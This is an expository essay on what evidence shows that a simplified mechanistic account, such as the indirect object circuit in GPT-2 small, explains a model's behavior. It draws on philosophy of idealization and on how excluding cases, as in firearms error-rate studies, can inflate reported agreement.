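# What Counts as Evidence That a Simplified Mechanistic Account Explains a Model's Behavior

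## What a simplified mechanistic account claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers examine and alter parts of a trained network to try to work out which parts produce a given behavior and by what steps. The networks are very large, but the researchers' descriptions are usually small, consisting of a few dozen components, a short list of steps, and a measure of how often the description matches what the network does. A simplified mechanistic account, or account for short, is a description of this kind, which names some internal parts and their roles and leaves out the rest.

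*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Anyone who relies on the resulting account depends on the testing. Researchers often say that an account "explains" a behavior, but the word can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

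### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which update these lists through a series of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

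The residual stream is the list of numbers at each token position, which is updated from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. Layers do this through attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens to read from. MLPs transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token, so the difference between two logits measures how strongly the model favors one token over the other.

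Since the components add their outputs to a shared stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers consider responsible for some behavior. In practice, they use the term more loosely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task, and points out that the result varies with how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the match. Researchers usually define the behavior with a dataset of prompts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes. A circuit is therefore specific to the dataset and test used to identify it.

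### The indirect object circuit

One of the most studied circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They examined GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

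One can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, striking out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out a version of this procedure. To find them, they looked first for heads that directly change the logits of the two names, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on back towards the input. The 26 heads fall into seven groups.

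| Group | Heads | Role on the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copied information to signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
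| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers stop working |

The main chain detects the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the other one. The last two groups fit this procedure less well. Negative name movers work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that they help the model hedge its predictions. The researchers found the backup heads by accident, when they disabled all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. The average logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

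Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. The researcher replaces the component's activation with an uninformative value, here an average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, and observes what changes. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the full model on a stated measure when the researcher ablates what lies outside it. The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

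### The general form of the claim

In results like this one, a rule R predicts the model's answer at a rate a on a set of inputs D, minus some excluded cases E. The rate a is the agreement between the rule and the model, and the share of D that remains is the coverage. Researchers may exclude a case because the rule gives no clear prediction, the model gives no clear answer, or human labelers disagree about it.

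For IOI, D is the set of sentences that the 15 templates can produce, and R is "the name that occurs once". E is empty, but D already excludes many sentences because every name is a single token and the subject always does the giving. The rate a is 99.3% if the model's answer is defined as whichever of the two names has the higher logit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy. The audit probably measures whether the model predicts the correct next token, while the 99.3% figure only compares two candidates.

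The 99.3% agreement between the rule and the model equals the model's accuracy, because on these sentences the rule always names the indirect object, which is the correct answer. We can compute this figure without examining any attention heads. A more informative test uses the circuit itself as R. We run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated and compare its choice with the intact model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scores circuits this way, against the model's choice rather than the correct answer, so a circuit gains credit for repeating the model's mistakes and loses credit for correcting them.

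### Four things "explains" can mean

The predictive claim is that the account's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. It does not describe the model's internals. The rule "the name that occurs once" would predict GPT-2 small's outputs equally well if the model computed them entirely in MLPs, or in a different set of heads.

A localization claim adds that the behavior depends on the named parts and not on the others. For IOI, the evidence is that the model kept most of its preference for the right name when Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head except the 26 named ones. They left the MLPs running, however, and when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their result therefore locates the behavior among the attention heads but doesn't show what the MLPs contribute.

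The algorithmic claim is that the named parts not only matter but also compute the steps the account assigns to them. Testing it requires experiments on the content of the signals. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues checked how often a name fed through a head came out among the head's five highest-scoring tokens. It did so more than 95% of the time for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the signal from the S-inhibition heads identifies the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. Replacing the information about the name with that of a random name lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the information about position lowered it to −0.99, so the wrong name now scored higher on average. "Strike out the repeated name" is therefore a fair summary of the heads' effect, but they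 produce it largely by signaling a position.

The evidence is uneven across the circuit. Wang and colleagues say they omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Of the eight backup heads, only four closely resemble name movers, and one attends mostly to the subject and copies it. An ablation score doesn't depend on whether these labels are right, because ablation tests a set of heads and not their descriptions.

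The completeness claim, that nothing outside the account matters to the behavior on the stated inputs, is the most demanding. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either succeeds. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half the mechanism. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came about as close to the full model's average as the 26-head circuit did, so faithfulness alone could not justify including ten heads that the researchers knew had an effect.

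They therefore tried a harder test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both alike. The effects were similar when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But the account failed the test when they searched for the worst case, as they acknowledge. They found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in average logit difference, or 87% of the model's original score.

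Evidence from the model's mistakes supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that the published circuit made the same choice as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Something that the circuit omits causes most of the errors, which are so rare on this task that they barely affect the average.

### Same function, different algorithm

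The predictive and algorithmic claims would still differ even if agreement were perfect. Computer scientists distinguish a function, which is a pairing of inputs with outputs, from an algorithm, which is a way of computing it. Sorting is a function that takes a list and returns the same items in order. Bubble sort computes it by repeatedly going through the list and swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order, until nothing needs swapping. Merge sort, which Moschovakis (1998) calls perhaps the simplest sorting algorithm to define, computes the same function by cutting the list in half, sorting each half by the same method, and merging the two results.

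Bubble sort and merge sort both turn the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too. A researcher who watched a machine running merge sort and proposed that it was running bubble sort would report 100% agreement, with no inputs excluded, and be wrong about how the machine works. The two algorithms differ only in the middle of the computation. After one pass, bubble sort holds 2, 3, 1, 4, while merge sort at its halfway point holds two sorted pieces, 2, 4 and 1, 3. A researcher can also replace the piece 2, 4 with 5, 7, which merge sort would have held at that point if the list had begun with 7, 5. Merge sort then returns 1, 3, 5, 7. Bubble sort has no corresponding step at which to make the replacement.

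*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses interventions to define when a system implements an algorithm. It does so when the states of the two can be translated into each other such that corresponding interventions have matching effects. The algorithm must therefore correctly predict what the system would do if its internal states were changed, as well as what it actually does.

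Neural networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 plus 6 is 2) with a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might use simple carrying. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then showed that some networks trained on this task treat each number as an angle and add the angles, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Others use a qualitatively different procedure, the Pizza algorithm, often in several imperfect copies at once.

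Whether two such networks differ depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both kinds and argued that, despite low-level differences, they carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a classical result about recovering a number from its remainders). Such abstraction has no natural stopping point. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) starts with a step-by-step causal model of bubble sort and removes detail until only the map from unsorted lists to sorted ones remains, and at that level bubble sort and merge sort are the same. An algorithmic claim therefore has to state its level of description, because at too high a level it is no different from the predictive claim.

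### Why safety needs more than a match

A mechanistic account is needed mainly for inputs that no one has tried, which are the ones that matter in safety work. For inputs already tried, the model's recorded answers would do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with identical behavior can work in very different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. They list the need for guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs among the main reasons to study mechanisms.

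To test the IOI account, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names occur twice. One of them first sends John and Mary to the store, then adds that Mary had a good day, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The rule eliminates both names, so it predicts no output. The model still prefers the subject 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences, and the indirect object in the rest. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Because the account holds that the model relies on detecting repetition, it gave researchers a reason to test such prompts, but they could not use it to predict which name the model would choose on a given one. The 99.3% could not help with that prediction either, because no sentence in D repeats both names. To extend a prediction to such a prompt, a researcher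 needs reason to think that the same steps still run there and that nothing outside the account takes over.

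## When a simplification still explains and when it misleads

An account that names 26 attention heads and leaves out the rest of the network is false as a description of the whole network. That alone doesn't count against it, because scientists often rely on descriptions they know to be false. For example, physicists derive the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, by treating molecules as points that never interact, although real molecules have a size and do interact. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood or omission an idealization.

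Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with an idealization that failed, a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. As a result, the model overstated the share of pollution from farms and understated the share from highways, and the modelers later removed the limit. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why the nitrogen model failed.

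Philosophers disagree about when a simplification still explains, and their answers lead to different verdicts on simplified accounts of the indirect object circuit. Suppose a researcher explains GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" by the main chain alone, which detects the repeated name and copies the other one. This account omits the two negative name movers, which lower the names' logits. Whether the omission is harmless depends on why one thinks idealizations work.

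### Leaving out what makes no difference

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) sorts idealizations by what scientists do and how they justify it. In a Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem to make it tractable. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice, 2018) attributes to the philosopher Ernan McMullin the view that such a simplification, though false, is acceptable as long as scientists can, at least in principle, replace it as their field progresses.

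By this standard, the omission is harmless if researchers can restore the two heads and doing so brings the account closer to the model. They can restore them, since the published circuit includes both. To test whether this helps, they would compare both versions of the account with the intact model on each prompt, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Researchers can't restore everything that a simplified account of a large network leaves out, because they would end up with the full network again. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use examples from physics to argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard, and that scientists can justify an idealization without fully reversing it. Restoring two attention heads and observing what changes is a partial check of this sort.

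A minimalist idealization keeps only the most important causes, and scientists have no plan to restore the others. Strevens (2011) gives the best-known defense in *Depth*. He argues that an explanation should include the factors that make a difference to whether a phenomenon occurs and omit those that affect only how it occurs. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, assumes that molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but the gas would obey the law either way. Readers also learn from this assumption that the collisions don't matter, which they might not have expected.

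Physicists can check that claim by writing the pressure as a series:

P / (ρRT) = 1 + Bρ + Cρ² + …

Here ρ is the amount of gas per unit of volume, and B and C depend on the temperature and on how the molecules interact. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. The missing terms are small in a thin gas, where ρ is small, but large in a highly compressed gas, where the law fails. The series shows when a physicist may ignore interactions and how large the resulting error is. A researcher who omits attention heads has no such series and has to find the error by experiment.

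Whether Strevens's criterion lets an account omit the negative name movers depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain the model's choice of "Mary" over "John", which these heads work against, we can settle the question by disabling both heads in the intact model and counting the prompts on which the choice changes. If there are none, the heads affect only how strongly the model prefers "Mary", and the account can omit them. But omitting them is a mistake if we want to explain the strength of the preference, because they affect it. They are also plausible causes of the rare errors where the model prefers "John", although the published circuit includes them and still fails to reproduce most of those errors.

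Weisberg's remaining kind, multiple-models idealization, uses several models of the same system. Chemists describe molecules with both valence bond and molecular orbital models, whose assumptions are incompatible, because no single model gives them everything they want. A researcher could similarly use the main chain to explain which name wins and a second account, which includes the negative name movers, to explain the model's confidence. Leaving those heads out of the first account is then harmless, provided each account passes tests on its own question. Researchers also need a rule for deciding which account to trust when the two conflict. Sullivan, who considers this approach for AI, calls finding such a rule a considerable undertaking.

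### Falsehoods that serve a purpose

Strevens allows scientists to distort only factors that make no difference to the outcome. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues that they may also distort some factors that do make a difference. Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large, which lets them ignore genetic drift, the random change in how common a trait is. If they want to understand how natural selection produced a trait, Potochnik considers the assumption acceptable even where drift affected the outcome, as long as it didn't swamp selection. If they want to understand the role of drift, the assumption is useless. If they want to represent every important influence on the trait, whether the assumption is acceptable depends on how important drift was.

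The negative name movers can take the place of drift in this example. A researcher can leave them out when explaining how detecting a repeated name steers the answer, even if they occasionally change it, but not when explaining why the model isn't more confident. If the aim is to list all important influences, the relevant evidence is a comparison of these heads' effect with that of the name movers. On Potochnik's view, researchers must therefore state their aim before any measurement can count for or against the omission.

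Catherine Elgin, whose work Potochnik builds on, treats truth as a threshold. A statement need only be true enough, which raises the question "True enough for what?" *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin 2022) makes the stronger claim that scientists should, not just may, neglect some features, because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for. Elgin also thinks the role a falsehood plays matters. The gas law can assume that molecules don't interact, but a theory of gases that asserted this as a central claim would be wrong. Likewise, a researcher can openly set the negative name movers aside, but would be wrong to report as a finding that every head attending to "Mary" from the end of the sentence raises the logit for "Mary". The evidence here includes the account's wording and the conclusions people draw from it.

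Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a crude model of a fluid in which particles hop between points on a grid. The model still reproduces the flow of real fluids. They argue that it explains the flow because physicists can show that the model and the real fluid both belong to a wide class of systems that behave alike at large scales, whatever their details. Physicists call this universality, and Rice uses it to justify idealized models more generally. On this view, experiments on GPT-2 small alone cannot show that omitting the negative name movers is harmless. Researchers would have to train many networks, find some with negative name movers and some without, and show why both kinds solve the task in the same way.

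Rice also doubts that one can justify idealizations one at a time. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be split into accurate, relevant parts and distorted, irrelevant ones. The backup heads are a reason for similar caution about networks. They take over when the name movers are disabled, and other heads may likewise change their behavior when the negative name movers are disabled. The experiment that Strevens's criterion requires would then measure the omitted heads' effect combined with the network's response to losing them.

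### Real parts and what-if questions

Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology and neuroscience expect an explanation to do more than identify a useful pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized to produce a phenomenon. It contrasts models of mechanisms with merely descriptive models, which don't aim to capture a system's causal structure. Under David Kaplan and Carl Craver's requirement, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

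Omitting two heads doesn't violate the requirement, which governs what a simplified account includes. The name movers and the S-inhibition heads are still real parts of GPT-2 small. Combining the name movers and negative name movers into one variable called "copying", set to their net effect, would be misleading because a single number would hide two opposed activities. Measuring each head's effect on the logits separately would reveal the problem.

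Biologists don't always meet this standard themselves. *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation* points out that explanations throughout the life sciences deliberately misrepresent causal relations among components, which conflicts with the reason mechanists give for wanting such explanations.

Mechanists also distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and steps that could produce the phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the parts and steps that do. Bubble sort is a how-possibly explanation of a machine that runs merge sort. The rule "strike out the repeated name" is a how-possibly explanation of GPT-2 small's behavior until someone finds the rule's steps inside the model. An incomplete account can still be how-actually if experiments support the steps it includes. Omitting the negative name movers is therefore a lesser fault than giving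 the wrong role to a head the account includes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. By this definition, omitting heads always reduces explanatory faithfulness somewhat, because the predicted residual stream will be inaccurate from the point where the missing heads write to it. But the definition makes faithfulness a matter of degree and sets no threshold for how much loss is too much.

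James Woodward's theory of explanation helps to decide which mismatches matter. He holds that an explanation lets us answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The gas law lets us predict what would happen to the pressure in a sealed container if someone heated it. The main chain lets us predict what GPT-2 small would do if the sentence repeated "Mary" instead of "John", or if someone reversed the signal that marks the position of the repeated name. It omits the negative name movers, so we can't use it to predict what the model would do if someone disabled them. The omission is harmless for the first two changes to GPT-2 small if the model responds to them as predicted, which researchers can test.

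### Idealized explanations of AI systems

Philosophers have applied these ideas to explainable AI, a field that mostly explains a complex model by building a second, simpler one. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses a method called LIME as its main example. To explain one decision, LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear equation to the results. The equation indicates which features of the input mattered most.

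Critics call this rationalization because the equation doesn't compute what the model computes, and their outputs sometimes differ. Fleisher grants both points but denies that they rule out understanding, since the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still helps people understand gases. Fleisher lists three signs that a misrepresentation is a useful idealization. It makes the explanation simple enough to grasp, it marks unimportant factors by setting them to an obviously false value such as zero, and it keeps attention on the causal pattern of interest. Because simple falsehoods are easy to invent, these signs count only in favor of an explanation that already fits the data and predicts well.

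Fleisher's defense is one of principle and doesn't establish how often current methods succeed. Fleisher concedes that LIME and a rival method called SHAP can disagree about which features drove the same decision. The defense also applies only partly to mechanistic accounts. A circuit consists of the model's own components, so the objection that an explanation works in a completely different way from the model is weaker against a circuit than against a linear equation, though it still applies fully to a one-line summary of the circuit.

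Sullivan gives researchers a procedure for checking whether an idealization succeeds. They first state the purpose of the explanation and the kind of idealization they are using, then turn the ideals behind it into a testable rule, and make sure the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. The idealization fails if any stage falls short or if the stages don't fit together. For minimalist idealizations, Sullivan proposes three possible rules, which have rough counterparts for circuits. In the table, b is the original model, e the explanation, and X the full set of input features.

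| Rule | What it requires | Counterpart for a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x | The account and the model always give the same answer |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every group Y of features that e treats as irrelevant | Disabling any group of omitted components leaves the answer unchanged |
| Prob | Another rule holds with a probability above a threshold t | The account agrees with the model often enough |

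LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. Sullivan cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. The weaker, probabilistic version of the rule lets them pass if the threshold t is low, but Sullivan doubts that even 0.8 is high enough to support a causal claim. People who ask why a model made a decision usually want the actual reason, not the most probable one, though a probable reason may be enough for debugging.

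The elimination rule comes closest to what we want for the negative name movers, and it is easy to apply because there are only two of these heads. A researcher disables the first, the second and then both, and checks the answer on every prompt. The rule is much harder to apply to everything the published circuit leaves out. The other 118 heads form more than 10³⁵ groups, so researchers can only sample groups or search for the worst one.

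Sullivan also shows that the same omission can be reasonable for one purpose and misleading for another. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant mainly because of the applicant's gender. An explanation meant to help the applicant get a different decision next time should mention only things the applicant can change, such as existing debt. Leaving out gender is reasonable for that purpose, but it hides the bias if the lender presents the same explanation as the reason for the decision.

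### Explanatory virtues and levels of description

One could also try to choose between accounts by their general merits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such merits from several traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. They call them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that researchers did not have at the time. Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score

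log P(data | E) − k(E)

where E is the explanation and k(E) its complexity. In other words, any added detail has to improve the fit by more than it costs in complexity.

We can use this score to decide whether the negative name movers belong in the account. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 13.3 bits, not counting the bits needed to describe what the heads do. Over 1,000 prompts, adding the pair improves the score if it raises the probability that the account gives to each observation by just under 1%. Over 100,000 prompts, a hundredth of that increase is enough. Two heads that push the logits down will probably clear this threshold easily if the data are the model's exact logits, but they may add nothing if the data record only which name had the higher logit. The score thus depends on how much data there is and what the researcher chose to record,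 so the researcher still has to decide what to explain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi examined four families of interpretability methods, including circuit analysis, and found that researchers often neglect simplicity, the search for general laws, and how well an explanation connects separate observations (unification and co-explanation). When researchers neglect unification and explain each behavior separately, they can omit the negative name movers from their account of one task without noticing that the same heads matter in another.

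Williams and colleagues question a different assumption, that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one. They argue that researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A researcher may then treat a group of heads as one component for one purpose and separate them for another. This freedom is limited because it is still a matter of fact whether a chosen division predicts the effect of an intervention.

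### The problem of edge cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against seeking short accounts of large models because such accounts lose what safety most depends on. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. If such an explanation were possible, they suggest, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Much of a model's complexity deals with a long tail of unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A short explanation leaves out those cases, which are often where the risks arise.

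They support the argument with a survey of disappointing results. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months analyzing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and identified a group of components that seemed to be involved. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have contributed.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks when the goal is to explain a single behavior. An account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences from 15 templates doesn't have to cover everything else the model can do. Fleisher accepts a version of the argument's premise, that a complex model would be unnecessary if a simple explanation matched it perfectly, but concludes only that useful explanations will be imperfect.

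The objection also can't be to simplification in general, because the method the AI Frontiers essay recommends discards detail too. The essay proposes studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule. Williams and colleagues add that searching for mechanisms doesn't require describing a model at the lowest level, since mechanisms exist at many levels. They also recommend studying how models behave in edge cases and where models break down, as evidence about the mechanism.

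These replies don't remove the concern about edge cases, but it applies only to some uses of an account. The ideal gas law works for a thin gas but not for a highly compressed one, and a biologist can ignore genetic drift when studying selection but not when studying drift itself. Likewise, an account that covers a model's usual behavior can help researchers find a bug or choose which inputs to test next. It can't support the claim that the model never does something dangerous if the danger lies in cases the account leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to reject it for that purpose.

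### Licensing an omission

The views above differ on what makes an idealization good, but in practice, under all of them, whether a researcher can leave a part out depends on the question, the domain and the error tolerance. The researcher has to state all three beforehand.

Let q(M, x) be the true answer to the question for model M in situation x, and q(A, x) the answer that account A gives. The domain D is the set of situations that the claim covers. With d as a measure of the difference between two answers, the researcher may leave the part out if

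d(q(M, x), q(A, x)) ≤ ε

for all x in D, except for at most a share δ of them. The tolerance consists of ε, the largest acceptable error in any one case, and δ, the share of cases in which a larger error is acceptable. If a single failure would be a disaster, δ has to be zero.

The question has to be specified before a simplified account can be judged, as indirect object identification shows. Suppose the question is which of the two names the model prefers, D is the set of sentences from the 15 templates, and the researcher accepts a wrong answer in 1% of cases. An account that always predicts the indirect object passes, because the model prefers the subject in only 0.7% of the sentences. But if the question is when the model makes mistakes, and D contains only the sentences where it prefers the subject, the same account is wrong every time.

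The contents of D also depend on the researcher's claim. For a predictive claim, D need only contain prompts. A localization claim requires situations with the omitted parts disabled, and an algorithmic claim requires situations with changes to the signals that the named parts send. A completeness claim has to hold for combinations of such changes, including ones nobody would think to try.

The researcher has to state these terms beforehand because almost any account will pass under terms chosen to suit it. Sullivan similarly warns against rescuing a failed explanation by declaring it a new kind of idealization, and insists that researchers justify the new kind independently. Removing awkward prompts from D after seeing the results has the same effect. The researcher may have good reasons to remove them, but the claim then covers only the remaining prompts.

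## How choosing and excluding cases changes the result

Researchers choose cases at several stages before they report an agreement figure. They pick a behavior, usually one the model performs well. They write prompt templates, which determine what the behavior looks like in practice. Many then keep only the prompts the model answers correctly, and some also drop prompts they consider ambiguous. Finally, they decide which results to publish.

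Choosing which inputs to test and excluding some of them later can both raise the figure, but coverage reflects only exclusions made after the original set is fixed. If a researcher never writes an awkward prompt, such as an indirect object sentence that repeats both names, its absence doesn't lower coverage.

### The arithmetic of exclusion

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 prompts, drops 200 as ambiguous, and finds that a rule predicts the model's answer on 736 of the remaining 800. Agreement is 736/800, or 92%, at 80% coverage. How often the rule matches the model on all 1,000 prompts depends on the 200 that nobody scored. If a is the agreement on the prompts kept, c the coverage, and u the agreement on the prompts dropped, then

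overall agreement = c·a + (1 − c)·u

Here c·a is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736, so the overall agreement is 73.6% if the rule fails on every dropped prompt and 93.6% if it succeeds on all of them. If the dropped prompts have two possible answers and the rule does no better than chance, it matches the model on about 100 of the 200, and the overall agreement is about 83.6%. The overall agreement is 92% only if the rule matches the model on 184 of the 200, the same rate as on the clear prompts. The rule could also do worse than chance, for example if something outside the account decides the ambiguous prompts and usually favors the answer the rule doesn't predict.

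This range is different from a margin of error. With 800 prompts, the sampling error on the 92% is about 2 percentage points either way, and it shrinks as the researcher adds prompts. The 20-point range stays the same as long as the researcher drops a fifth of the prompts. Scoring some of the dropped prompts would narrow it. If the researcher scores 50 of them, chosen at random, and the rule matches the model on 30, the estimate for all 1,000 is about 86%, give or take 3 points.

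### Three grounds for dropping a case

How much readers can rely on the 92% figure depends on why the researcher dropped the other prompts. The table gives an example of each reason, using the rule that the model outputs the name that occurs once.

| Ground for exclusion | Example | When one can apply it to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the input, fixed beforehand | Both names occur twice, so the rule gives no answer | Before running the model |
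| The model's low confidence | The logits of the two names differ by less than 0.5 | After running the model, but before comparing its answer with the rule's |
| The account's failure to fit | The rule gives "Mary" and the model prefers "John" | Only after comparing the two answers |

If the researcher selects cases by a property of the input, anyone with a new prompt can check whether the 92% applies to it. Disagreement among human labelers also counts as such a property, provided they label the prompts without seeing the model's answers.

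Low confidence is a weaker reason to exclude a prompt. It isn't circular, because the model's confidence doesn't depend on whether the account is right, and a monitoring system could check the logits before anyone acts on the output. But it doesn't help someone who wants to predict what the model will do without running it. It also removes the close calls, where a small influence from outside the account can most easily change the answer and the model may be relying on different circuits altogether. Agreement on the remaining prompts therefore probably overstates how complete the account is.

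Dropping a prompt because the account fails on it is circular. If our researcher also drops the 64 prompts that the rule got wrong, agreement rises to 100% at 73.6% coverage. A coin flip would match the model on about 500 of 1,000 two-way prompts, so by dropping the rest, the researcher could report 100% agreement at about 50% coverage. Such a figure doesn't help us predict the model's behavior on a new prompt, because we can't tell whether the claim covers the prompt until we know whether the account fits it. Dropping failures can't inflate the product of coverage and agreement, c·a, which stays at 73.6% here, and dropping a success lowers it.

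Circularity is harder to spot when the researcher looks through the failures for something they have in common. Suppose 40 of the 64 failures and 60 of the successes mention a place. Dropping these 100 prompts raises agreement to 676/700, or 96.6%. The exclusion rule refers only to the input, so anyone can apply it before seeing the results. But the researcher chose it to remove these failures, so some of the improvement may be luck, and a fair test needs new prompts.

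### Inconclusive results in firearms studies

Forensic scientists have argued for years over the same calculation. Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can conclude identification (the same gun), elimination (different guns) or inconclusive. Researchers measure how often examiners are wrong through black-box studies, in which examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, note that most of these studies have produced very small error rates.

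How small these error rates are depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports an FBI study in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. When the bullets came from different guns, the examiners made 961 correct eliminations and 20 false identifications, and answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times. These counts yield three very different error rates.

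| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total but don't count them as errors | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Count them as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.2% |

Monson and colleagues reported the lowest of these, following what *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) describes as common practice. They argue that an inconclusive answer can't be wrong because it makes no claim about the source, and that an examiner who admits a bullet has too few marks for a decision is doing better than one who guesses. Critics reply that the researchers know the correct answer. Maria Cuellar, a statistician quoted in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), compares the practice to giving students credit for writing "inconclusive" on an exam. *Methodological Problems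 in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) goes further and concludes that flaws in design and analysis invalidate every study it reviewed, leaving the error rates unknown.

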